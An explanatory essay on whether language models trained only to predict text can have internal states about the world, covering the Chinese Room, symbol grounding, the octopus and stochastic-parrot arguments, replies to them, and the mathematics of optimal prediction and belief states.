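# Can a system that only predicts text represent the world?

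## What it is to predict text and what it is to represent something

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights mainly by having the network predict what comes next in trillions of words of web pages, books and computer code. The resulting models can answer questions about cities, chemistry and medieval history, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether anything inside them is about cities or chemistry. One view is that a system that has only ever predicted text can track nothing except text, while another is that learning to predict text well may produce internal states that track what the text describes.

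The disagreement is hard to follow without definitions, because writers on both sides use "simple", "represent" and "grounded" in more than one sense.

### Predicting the next token

Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary that includes whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four candidates, where "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

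Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the dominant design for language models, every layer contains an operation called attention, which updates each token's list with a weighted sum of information from the other tokens (in a text-generating model, only the earlier ones). Tokens that matter more in the context get larger weights. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, attention can bring information from "class" into the list for "it" (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). The lists of numbers that layers produce while the network processes an input are called activations, and most of the evidence about what models represent concerns them.

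From the final activation the network computes a score for each vocabulary item. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

p(i) = e^u(i) / Σ e^u(j)

In the example above the scores were 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5.

Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction was, and this measure is the loss. For one position in the text it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

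loss = −ln p(correct token)

The loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22 nats. The loss is 2.30 nats at a probability of 0.1, 4.61 at 0.01, and zero at 1. A text with only the first two of these predictions would have an average loss of 1.26 nats. Training lowers this average over the whole corpus. For each batch of text, an algorithm calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly in those directions. Nobody has to label the data, since the correct token at each position is already in the text.

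The loss depends only on the probability the network gives the correct token, not on how it arrived at that probability, so learning many different kinds of regularity can reduce it. Jurafsky and Martin list some sentences a model might have to complete. Finishing one about roses, dahlias and peonies with "flowers" draws on a fact about categories, and naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* draws on literary history. A model that has often read "The professor said that he" may also come to associate professors with men. Learning facts and learning prejudices both reduce the loss if the corpus contains them. This leaves open whether a model that has learned to put "Virginia Woolf" in the right place thereby has a state that is about Virginia Woolf.

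### What "simple" describes

People who call language models simple may mean the training objective, the elementary operations or the learned mechanism. The training objective is the quantity that training adjusts the model to improve. The elementary operations are multiplications, additions and a few fixed functions such as softmax. The learned mechanism is the computation that the trained network carries out to produce probabilities from a given text.

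The simplicity of the training objective and of each arithmetic operation tells us little about the mechanism a network learns. Suppose a model must continue "The keys to the cabinet". It could have learned to match the verb to the nearest noun and favour "is", or to find the grammatical subject, however far back it is, and favour "are". Both mechanisms consist of multiplications and additions, and both could result from training on the same loss. They would also score equally well on sentences where the subject is right beside the verb, so one has to test the trained network or look inside it to find out which it has. Millière and Buckner describe one such test, a 2025 experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, in which models that had seen only sentences with subject and verb side by side still got agreement right when many words came between them.

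Developers train language models to minimise prediction error. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to conclude from this that the models only predict tokens and therefore can't have more sophisticated capacities. The training objective doesn't specify the mechanism a model uses to meet it, just as knowing that an animal's ancestors all left descendants doesn't explain how its eye works.

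The distinction between objective and mechanism does not support enthusiasts either, because impressive behaviour can come from mere retrieval. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a gigantic database of possible exchanges. Language models are not literally Blockheads, since they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. A more careful sceptic can still hold that they succeed mostly by interpolating between familiar examples, and can point to cases where trivially rewording a problem makes performance collapse. Experiments can provide evidence about this claim, which concerns the learned mechanism. "It only predicts the next token" is a claim about the objective, and much of the dispute over meaning in language models comes from treating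 a claim about the objective as if it established one about the mechanism, or the reverse.

### Base models and deployed models

A base model is a language model trained only on next-token prediction. It continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. To make a chatbot, developers train the base model further, which is called post-training. Jurafsky and Martin divide post-training into two stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with suitable responses. The prediction loss is the same as before, but people have chosen the text to teach a way of responding. In preference alignment, the model trains on pairs of possible responses, one of which has been marked as better, usually by a person, and it becomes more likely to produce the preferred response. The most advanced models are also trained in a further stage to write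 out intermediate steps before they answer.

A deployed chatbot still outputs a probability for each possible next token, but those probabilities now reflect what people or automatic checks have approved, and no longer estimate how a web page would continue. The chatbots most people use were therefore not trained only to predict text, and their success is not by itself evidence of what prediction alone can produce. A base model, by contrast, is trained only to predict text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) make their clearest case that model outputs can be about the world for models that have been through preference training, and a more tentative case for models trained on prediction alone.

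### Vehicle, content and error

Machine-learning researchers use "representation" freely for almost any internal encoding that a network can use. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this as engineering vocabulary, but they object when researchers drift from it into the more demanding notion that philosophers of mind use. Their example is the claim that large models come to encode their inputs in similar ways because they are all approaching the structure of one reality. Similar encodings in two models show that the models organise their inputs alike, but don't establish what either encoding is about.

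Under the demanding notion, a representation has a vehicle and content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing. For a map, it is ink on paper; in a language model, the candidates are activations or patterns within them. The content is what the representation is about and how it portrays that thing. Content determines the conditions under which the representation is correct, so a state can misrepresent when its content does not fit the facts.

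A representation has a definite subject and can be wrong about it, and correlation alone cannot provide this. The liquid in a thermometer rises and falls with the temperature of the bulb. If sunlight falls on the bulb, the column stands higher than the air temperature warrants, but exactly as high as a bulb that warm will make it. The reading is an error only if the column is supposed to indicate air temperature, and the correlation does not supply that standard. In contrast, a map of Paris that shows a bridge where the Seine has none still represents Paris, but does so incorrectly.

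The philosopher Jerry Fodor turned this into a general difficulty, the disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a dog is in view, and occasionally when a horse is in view in poor light. In the second case, the state seems to misrepresent a horse as a dog. But if the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, and it is never mistaken. Landau and Keren add that the causal path from the dog to the brain includes other things, such as the pattern of reflected light and the image on the retina, and correlation does not single out the dog as what the state represents. Most proposed solutions appeal to the state's function, which the history of evolution, learning or training is supposed to determine.

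In their 2026 Brains Blog post *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which shares its title with their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that any theory of content for neural networks should separate content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify the vehicles that carry content, and help predict what will happen when researchers alter them.

### Content about words and content about the world

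A language model might represent features of language itself, such as whether a subject is singular or plural. Suppose a model reads a sentence with a singular subject and produces a plural verb. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to tell singular from plural subjects. If the probe classifies this subject as plural, they can shift the activation towards "singular", leave the rest of the encoded information intact, and see whether the verb changes. If it does, Millière and Buckner count this as evidence, open to revision, that the original mistake was a misrepresentation, meaning that an internal state had the wrong content and caused the wrong output. They add that the test presupposes some theory of what the state is supposed to represent. Without one, the test shows only that the state played a causal role in producing the verb.

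The content in this example is linguistic, meaning that it concerns words and their patterns of use. Worldly content concerns things outside language, such as cities, colours or diseases. Millière and Buckner find converging evidence that language models represent syntactic features, and treat whether they represent worldly content as a further question. Someone who doubts that models represent worldly content can therefore still accept that a base model represents something.

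The two kinds of content are hard to tell apart because a state that correlates with one will usually correlate with the other. An activation pattern that appears whenever a text concerns Paris correlates with discussion of the city, but it correlates just as well with the words "Paris", "Louvre" and "Eiffel" and the words that tend to appear near them. This is a new form of Fodor's problem of choosing which point on the causal path a state represents, with the city at one end of the path and the word at the other.

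Another distinction is between extrinsic and intrinsic meaning. The map of Paris has content about the world and can be wrong, but only because people draw and read maps, so its meaning is extrinsic. A person's thought about Paris does not seem to need an outside reader, and philosophers call such meaning intrinsic. A chatbot's sentences clearly mean something to the people who read them. The dispute is over whether the states that produced those sentences have any content of their own. The sceptical suspicion, as Coelho Mollo and Millière put it, is that all the meaning lies in the eye of the beholder.

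### Five senses of grounding

Researchers often frame the same question as whether a model's states are "grounded". The term comes from Stevan Harnad's 1990 symbol grounding problem, the problem of how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything apart from the interpretation people give them. Language models compute over vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of symbols, so their version is called the "vector grounding problem". Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five different relations that have been called "grounding".

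| Sense of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Dog" and actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A concept and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Dog" and a stored visual image of a dog |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Dog" and "pet", "furry" |
| Communicative | The interpretations of two speakers | Checking that both mean the same thing by "dog" |
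| Epistemic | An expression and a store of information | "Dog" and a database of facts about dogs |

A base model plausibly has a good deal of relational grounding. Training tends to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so distances between vectors reflect how people use the words. But this grounding relates words only to other words. Harnad's own remedy was sensorimotor grounding, and many people share the intuition that a system with a camera would be better off. Linking the word "dog" to an image of a dog, though, connects one internal representation to another, and we can still ask what makes the image represent dogs and not just a pattern of pixels. We can ask the same about the entries in a database. Communicative grounding seems to presuppose the ability we are trying to explain, because two speakers can hardly settle which dog they mean unless each of them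 can already mean a dog.

The remaining sense is referential grounding, the connection by which a representation is about something in the world without anyone having to interpret it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only this sense is relevant to the vector grounding problem but argues that the problem remains unsolved. The two sides disagree about whether language models have this connection.

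### Representation without understanding

A system can have states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not claiming that a model knows what its words mean. They think grounded states may be an important step towards understanding but are unlikely to be enough for it. No one supposes that a neuron in the visual cortex understands what an edge is, but according to the theories of representation they draw on, some of these neurons represent edges, and misrepresent when they fire with no edge present.

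Some critics reject this division. In a comment beneath Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, one reader objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity changes nothing in principle. The objection may be right about understanding, but it has less force against representation, because the theories at issue already require more than correlation. The same reader also held that no causal relations, however complex, could make a state be about something. If so, the problem applies to brains as much as to language models. A second reader raised this point by asking how the electrical potentials and chemical compounds in our brains come to mean anything.

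## The argument that prediction is too simple to give meaning

People often conclude from a description of how language models work that nothing inside one could be about the world. For a base model, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A base model learns only to predict the next token, does so by arithmetic, and receives nothing except text.
2. Such a system deals only with the form of language, meaning which tokens occur, in what order and how often.
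3. A system that deals only with form has no states that are about things outside language.
4. Therefore, no state of a base model is about anything outside language.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and few people dispute premise 1. Sceptics defend premises 2 and 3 by appealing to different parts of premise 1, which gives three separate arguments. The argument from the objective is that training rewards only prediction, so prediction is all the model does. The argument from the operations is that multiplication and addition work the same way whatever the numbers mean, and that doing more of them cannot change this. The argument from the input is that a system that receives only text has no way to connect the text to anything else.

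Refuting one of these arguments may not refute the others, because they can apply to different systems. The argument from the input would not apply to a robot that learned from its own camera to avoid walls, but the robot's controller would still run on arithmetic. If a text-only model were trained to give true answers instead of likely ones, the argument from the objective would no longer apply, but its input would still be only text.

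### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument that a system's operations are not enough to give it understanding is older than language models. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for correlating the symbols in one batch with those in another. By following the rules, he can produce strings of symbols that Chinese speakers outside the room read as sensible answers to their questions, but he still understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because a computer running a program does what he does in the room.

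Searle's target was what he called strong AI, which *Chinese Room Argument*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes as the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He did not object to using computers to simulate thought. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds a broader target, functionalism, the view that something's causal role makes it a mental state, not what it is made of.

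Searle's story doesn't depend on what the program was built to do, whether a person or a training process produced it, or whether its input is text. He held that attaching cameras and microphones to the room would only give him more symbols to shuffle, or "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) puts it. When critics objected that neural networks don't follow a rulebook, he replied with a "Chinese gym", in which many people pass symbols around according to rules (*Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, 2019). He said that neither the people nor the gym would come to know what the symbols mean.

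The most common objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply, which says that Searle is only one part of the room and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, so that the whole system would be part of him, and he would still not understand Chinese. He also thought the reply would attribute minds to too many things. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out that one can describe a stomach as processing information. It is fair to require that a theory of representation not count the stomach's states as being about things.

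The memorisation answer is weaker. It assumes that people are aware of everything that goes on inside them, and they are unaware of much of it. If the rules for answering questions about a story included a running tally of which character is in which room, Searle could update the tally without knowing what it was for. His ignorance would not be evidence about whether the tally represents where the characters are, just as a neuron's ignorance is not evidence about what a brain represents. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* interprets the thought experiment as a challenge to explain how a system could understand Chinese when its central symbol manipulator does not.

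### Would the argument from operations apply to neurons?

Brains also consist of parts that do simple things. In a textbook description, a neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires if the total is high enough. No step in this process involves knowing what a face is. If meaningless steps were enough to rule out representation, no pattern of firing in a brain could represent a face either. Anyone who thinks that brains represent things but computers don't needs to base that view on some other difference between them.

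In 1980, Searle discussed a reply to his argument involving a program that simulates a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron. He answered that the program would copy only the formal pattern of the firing and would lack the brain's causal powers, the physical properties that produce mental states. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes his related position on consciousness as biological naturalism, because he treats consciousness as a biological phenomenon that depends on mechanisms with the right causal powers.

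Searle's position is consistent, but it no longer relies on the simplicity of the operations. If a program of any complexity would fail, it doesn't matter that a language model "only multiplies numbers". Meaning depends instead on a property of nervous tissue that Searle left for others to identify. Even if conscious understanding needs that property, the more modest kind of representation at issue here may not. Philosophers' theories of neural representation mostly appeal to what a state carries information about and how the system uses it, and a computer could in principle satisfy such conditions. So the argument from simple operations either proves too much or rests on an unexplained claim about biology.

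### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad's symbol grounding problem grew out of the Chinese Room, but it identifies a different fault, which is that the symbols are connected only to other symbols. In 1990 he compared this to trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where looking up a word leads only to more words and never to the things they refer to. The conversation in Searle's room means something to the Chinese speaker outside, but *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) reports Harnad's view that this meaning is "parasitic" on what the speaker already knows.

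This supports the argument from the input. However clever the dictionary user is, and whatever operations they carry out on the entries, they lack a connection between some of the words and what those words stand for. Harnad was also more hopeful than Searle. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Searle's criticism covers neural networks as well as symbolic programs, while Harnad criticized only symbolic programs and thought that combining them with neural networks could solve the problem.

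Harnad has since applied the point to language models. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on the blog Skywritings, he distinguishes direct from indirect grounding. A word is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle the things it refers to, as most people can with apples. Other words can be grounded indirectly, through descriptions made of words that are already grounded. Harnad and his colleagues had asked in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) how many words must be directly grounded before definitions can supply the rest of a dictionary, and he puts the figure at around 1,000. Those words can't all be grounded in other words, because their definitions would be circular.

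An anonymous correspondent argued to Harnad that language models are grounded in the experience of the people who wrote their training text, much as blind people learn about colour from the sighted. Harnad replied that blind people can use such descriptions because they have directly grounded enough other words through their own senses and actions, whereas a text-only model has grounded none. He doesn't think computing with vectors changes this, because vector algebra also manipulates symbols whose shapes are arbitrary. He would take a language model seriously if it were also an autonomous robot that could recognise and manipulate the referents of a minimal set of words at roughly human scale.

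The figure of 1,000 makes Harnad's requirement look modest. He allows that most of what people know came to them in words, and he does not require a model to have contact with everything mentioned in its text. But he assumes that grounding must be a capacity to recognise and handle things, and someone with a different theory of how words or thoughts get their referents has no reason to accept that. His argument shows that definitions alone cannot give words their meaning, but it does not show that only sensorimotor skill could supply what is missing.

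### The octopus and the parrot

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known modern version of the argument from the input. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) retells their story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A super-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place, with messages that resemble what B would have sent. But the octopus has never dealt with a coconut, and when A writes about coconuts, it has no way to link the signal to one.

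Bender and Koller suppose that their octopus is extremely intelligent and has unlimited skill at finding patterns, yet they still deny that it learns what the messages mean. Their argument therefore does not depend on prediction being simple. In Freire and colleagues' summary, Bender and Koller understood meaning as the relation between linguistic expressions and speakers' communicative intentions, and claimed that exposure to form alone gives no access to it. Williams notes that they were asking whether a model could understand language, and he adapts their challenge to ask whether a model could have internal states about the world.

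The story also includes the prediction that the octopus will give itself away when a good answer requires connecting words to circumstances it cannot observe. Later models make this look less certain. Millière and Buckner cite results in which language models match people on commonsense reasoning problems, although models good enough for advanced mathematics can still fail on variants of trick questions such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Even if these failures disappeared, someone who accepts the story could keep its claim about meaning and say that a perfect impostor still wouldn't know what a coconut is.

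Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described language models as "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that put together plausible strings of words without reference to what the words mean. People now use the phrase as a synonym for "just a next-token predictor", but *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber 2024) argues that the two claims are distinct. A parrot mimics sounds without predicting words, and a mechanism that predicts words might in principle also use meanings. Anyone who infers that a system is a parrot because it predicts words must therefore show that a predictor can't be sensitive to meaning, which is the point in dispute.

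Freire and colleagues read the metaphor as a warning that training leaves out the grounded, communicative and social relation to meaning that human speakers have. They add that it doesn't deny that models have capacities or learned internal structure. Read this way, the metaphor resembles the octopus argument, and they think it works only if meaning depends on relations to things outside the system. Anyone who thinks words get their meaning from their relations to other words can reject that premise.

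### Titus and the statistical explanation

Lisa Miracchi Titus asks which hypothesis best explains how existing models behave, whereas the thought experiments concern what could not happen in principle. In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (2024), she proposes a necessary condition, the Functioning Criterion. A system has semantic understanding only if the meanings of its internal states help to causally explain why it works and behaves as it does. She allows for the sake of argument that formal properties, such as patterns of activation, might ultimately drive everything in such a system. Unlike Searle, she therefore sets a condition that a computer could meet.

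She argues that language models probably don't meet it, because there is a simpler explanation. People place words according to their meanings, so the placement of words correlates strongly with what they mean. A system sensitive only to placement will therefore produce text that looks meaningful. She calls this the Statistical Hypothesis, and she thinks we should prefer it until we find something it can't explain.

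One of Titus's cases is Word2Vec, a system from 2013 that learned a vector for each word by predicting nearby words. To solve the analogy "Switzerland is to Swiss as Cambodia is to ...", researchers take the vector for "Cambodia", subtract the one for "Switzerland", add the one for "Swiss", and look for the nearest word, ideally "Cambodian". One version of Word2Vec got 55% of a set of semantic analogies right. Titus accepts that the vectors carry information about nationality, in the sense that relations among them correlate with it. But the two pairs of words also occur in similar relative positions in text, and she thinks this similarity is enough to explain the result.

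Titus applies the same reasoning to a famous error in human judgement. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read that Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. They tended to judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. That can't be so, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 2017 Bhatia found the same pattern in three word-vector models, whose vector for Linda's description was closer to "feminist bank teller" than to "bank teller". He suggested that similar vectors might underlie the human judgement. Titus answers that descriptions like Linda's often occur near the word "feminist", so the models can make the error without any sensitivity to what being a feminist involves.

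She also does not think that training on human feedback or images changes this conclusion. OpenAI reported in 2022 that feedback training had doubled the truthfulness of its InstructGPT model on one benchmark, but nearly all of the gain came from replies such as "I have no comment" in place of wrong answers. For image models, she argues that the visual patterns that go with the caption "dollar bill" are unlikely to be properties of dollar bills themselves. A picture of a bill can share its right-angled corners, but a photograph taken at an angle shows a trapezoid.

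Titus's argument is strongest for older systems. Word2Vec has one fixed vector per word, and saying that it records which words occur in similar places comes close to a full account of what it does. The same explanation is less informative for a large transformer, because any mechanism that predicts text well is sensitive to the statistics of text, including one that keeps track of which city a passage is about. The Statistical Hypothesis rules out that mechanism only if it specifies how the model uses the statistics, but then it needs evidence from inside the model and loses some of its advantage in simplicity. Titus partly agrees. She says she has not definitively shown that these models lack understanding, and she endorses experiments that alter a network's internal states to see which description best predicts the effects. In 2023 she knew of none on GPT-3 or ChatGPT. In her view, such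 an experiment would have to show that variables standing for meanings explain the model's workings better than variables standing for word statistics, which requires more than showing that a semantic description fits.

### Replies to the argument from the objective

Millière and Buckner call the step from "trained to predict" to "only predicts" the redescription fallacy, which confuses the training objective with the mechanism the model learns. They add that people who commit this fallacy also forget post-training, but that point doesn't apply to base models, which have had none.

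The fallacy Millière and Buckner describe is to infer a particular limit on a model from the name of its training task, without arguing for that limit. They do not claim that facts about training tell us nothing about what a model can do. Mathematicians can prove that a transformer of a given kind cannot compute certain things, however it is trained. Millière and Buckner also say it is reasonable to think that the training data and the objective limit what a model can represent.

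Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that the phrase "next-token predictor" confuses levels of optimisation, and he describes three such levels in people. First, evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, though someone doing a sum isn't thinking about either. Second, on one influential theory, the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input. Third, that learning produces habits and mental models, such as carrying the one. For an AI system, the corresponding levels are the company that designs it, next-token prediction, and whatever the trained network does. On this view, training a model to predict tokens doesn't show that it isn't really doing arithmetic, just as selection for reproduction doesn't show that people aren't.

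His example of a learned mechanism comes from research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This is next-token prediction, since the line break is a token. The researchers found that the model represents quantities such as the current line's character count as positions along helix-like curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating one curve against another. This mechanism would be hard to guess from the training objective, and it is very different from looking up which token most often follows the last one.

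But the curves track a count of characters, which is a fact about text. The example shows that prediction can produce an elaborate mechanism, and a sceptic can accept this while still doubting that the model represents the world. When Alexander says that the inside of a model "probably looks like a world-model", he is relying on a parallel with brains. That parallel is loose because a brain's predictions include the sight and sound of a tiger, whereas a language model predicts the word "tiger".

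Grzankowski and colleagues ask why someone who reduces language models to next-token predictors should not reduce them further, to number crunchers. The usual answer is that prediction is the right description because developers optimised the number crunching for predicting tokens. But developers then optimise the same models for answering questions and giving advice, so by the same reasoning the models do these things too. On the authors' view, a new use gives a thing a new function only if it also guides the thing's further development. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started refining it for children. WD-40, by contrast, is used as a lubricant, but as far as the authors can tell, its makers never redesigned it for that purpose.

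Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that token prediction cannot explain why models differ in what they can do. Suppose that one model can answer questions about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not about how to whisk an egg, while another gives good baking advice but cannot answer questions about baseball. Both predict tokens, so token prediction alone cannot explain the difference. They compare people who insist on describing models only as token predictors with defenders of the "gene's-eye view" in biology, who hold that natural selection acts only on genes. Critics of that view point out that genes work only as parts of integrated genomes, and that selection on a gene can oppose selection on the genome. Some genetic elements, for example, spread by copying themselves even though this disrupts the genome around them. The philosopher David Hull concluded that evolutionary theory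 needs two kinds of unit, the replicators that get copied and the "interactors", such as organisms, whose interactions with the world determine which replicators spread. Grzankowski and colleagues think that tokens are like replicators. A model builds its answer one token at a time, but an explanation of why the answer makes sense also has to include the larger structure that the model has learned.

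The biological comparison supports only a modest objection to saying that models "just" predict text. The paper backs the comparison with a formal likeness between natural selection and reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries out responses and repeats the ones that succeed. Base models don't learn by trial and error in that way, because the training text supplies the right answers, but the point about levels of explanation doesn't depend on the likeness. The paper describes what the model has learned as a network of associations among tokens, which contains syntactic and "possibly" semantic structure. It sets aside the question of whether models are sensitive to meaning.

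### What the replies leave standing

These replies all show that training a model to predict text doesn't establish that it lacks representations of the world. Such training doesn't establish that the model has them either. A network might have a rich and surprising internal mechanism that is entirely about text, as the character-counting curves seem to be. Titus's question about which explanation best fits the behaviour is still a good one, and only evidence about particular models can answer it.

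The training objective is still relevant, because many theories tie what a state represents to its function, and so to its selection history. Grzankowski and colleagues reason this way when they say that training on human feedback makes a model into an adviser. The same reasoning suggests that a base model's internal states have the function of tracking whatever helps to predict text. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has objected that predicting text is the wrong sort of task to give those states functions involving the world. His objection avoids the redescription fallacy because it uses the training objective as evidence of what the mechanism is for, not as a description of the mechanism.

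The argument from the input is the hardest to rebut, because none of the replies gives a text-only system any contact with coconuts. Its defenders disagree about what contact would require. Searle thought that cameras would make no difference, Harnad thinks that a robot might succeed, and Titus extends her doubts to models trained on images and captions together. Access to software tools doesn't settle the question either. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) cites GeneGPT, a system that lets a language model query genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Its answers depend on records that biologists compiled by studying real genes, but the model receives those records as text.

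The argument is most open to challenge at the step from "the model sees only text" to "the model has no connection with the world". The octopus receives the signal for "coconut" partly because A has found some coconuts, so a state that responds to the signal has an indirect causal link to coconuts. Williams doubts that this reply will be easy to develop, because people so often talk about things that are absent, past, imaginary or false. The correlation between a word and its referent is therefore loose, though not zero. A system could have states about coconuts while dealing only with text if an indirect link is enough, and premise 3 would then be false. But if the link must run through the system's own senses and actions, no discovery about the mechanism inside a text-only model could show that its states are about coconuts.

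## What accurate prediction requires, mathematically

The name of a model's training task doesn't establish the model's limits, but we can work out mathematically part of what doing the task well requires. The best possible predictor gives the true probability of each next token. For many kinds of data, those probabilities depend on hidden conditions that the predictor has to estimate from what it has seen.

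### The loss as entropy plus divergence

In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) point out that the loss for a single prediction is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token that came next. No single forecast can do that every time, because the same context can continue in different ways, so the best forecast is the one with the lowest average loss.

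Let p(y) be the true probability that token y follows a given context, and q(y) the probability that the model gives it. Since the loss is −ln q(y) when y comes next, the expected loss in that context is

−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)]

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the next token, which measures how unpredictable it is given the context. Nothing about the model changes it. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p for every token. (This follows from the fact that ln z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Setting z = q/p shows that minus the divergence is at most Σq − Σp, which can't be above zero.)

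Suppose the next symbol is 1 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise. A model that forecasts 0.55 for a 1 has an expected loss of 0.688 nats, which is the entropy of the symbol. A model that forecasts 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.847 nats, and the extra 0.159 is the divergence between the true distribution and the forecast.

The average loss over all contexts is lowest only when the model gives the true conditional probabilities in every context that can occur. This assumes that text is sampled from some stable process, and it applies to the expected loss on new text from that process. On a fixed training corpus, a large enough model could get a lower loss by memorising the corpus than by giving the true probabilities. The loss does not constrain a model's predictions in contexts that never occur.

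### Two hidden coins

A small example shows what getting the probabilities right can involve. Someone has two biased coins, tosses one at a time, and reports each result as a 1 or a 0. One coin gives a 1 with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.2. Either coin is equally likely to be tossed first, and after each toss the person switches coins with probability 0.1. The predictor sees only the 1s and 0s.

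Let b be the probability that the next toss uses the 0.9 coin. The best forecast of a 1 is 0.9b + 0.2(1 − b). At the start b is 0.5, so the forecast is 0.55. If the first toss gives a 1, the predictor updates in two steps:

1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the 0.9 coin produced that 1 is (0.5 × 0.9)/0.55, or about 0.82.
2. The person may since have switched, so the probability that the next toss uses the 0.9 coin is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 0.75.

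The next forecast is then 0.73. Repeating the two steps gives the other forecasts.

| Tosses so far | Probability that the 0.9 coin is next | Best forecast of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 1, 0 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 0, 1 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The last two histories each contain one 1 and one 0, but they require different forecasts because the more recent toss is better evidence of which coin is now in use. A predictor that only counts 1s and 0s can't distinguish these histories. The number b contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future, so a predictor that keeps b can discard the tosses themselves.

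This complicates Titus's contrast between sensitivity to statistics and sensitivity to meaning. The predictor can use only the statistics of the stream, but it predicts best by calculating the probability of something that never appears in the stream. Titus could reply that b is still just a function of the tosses, and that we can calculate it without mentioning coins. That is true, but the coins still explain why this function predicts better than a count.

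### Belief states and causal states

The coin process is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among hidden states and produces a token at each move. The probabilities that an ideal predictor assigns to the hidden states, given the tokens so far, are its belief state. If η is the list of these probabilities, then after the token x the new belief state is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1)

Here T(x) is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i produces x and moves to state j. The final bold 1 in the formula is a column of ones, which adds up the entries of ηT(x). Dividing by this total makes the new probabilities sum to one. For the coins, T(1) has the rows (0.81, 0.09) and (0.02, 0.18). Multiplying the starting belief (0.5, 0.5) by this table gives (0.415, 0.135). These numbers sum to the forecast, 0.55, and dividing them by it gives 0.75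 and 0.25, as before.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state without mentioning hidden states. It is any function of the past tokens that is as useful as the whole past for predicting all future tokens. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

Computational mechanics, a theory associated with the physicists James Crutchfield and Cosma Shalizi, groups pasts together if they imply the same probabilities for the entire future, and calls each group a causal state. An optimal predictor has to distinguish pasts in different groups but can ignore differences within a group. Predicting a process can therefore require more states than generating it. The coin process has only two hidden states, but the two possible first tosses lead to two new values of b, and longer histories lead to many more.

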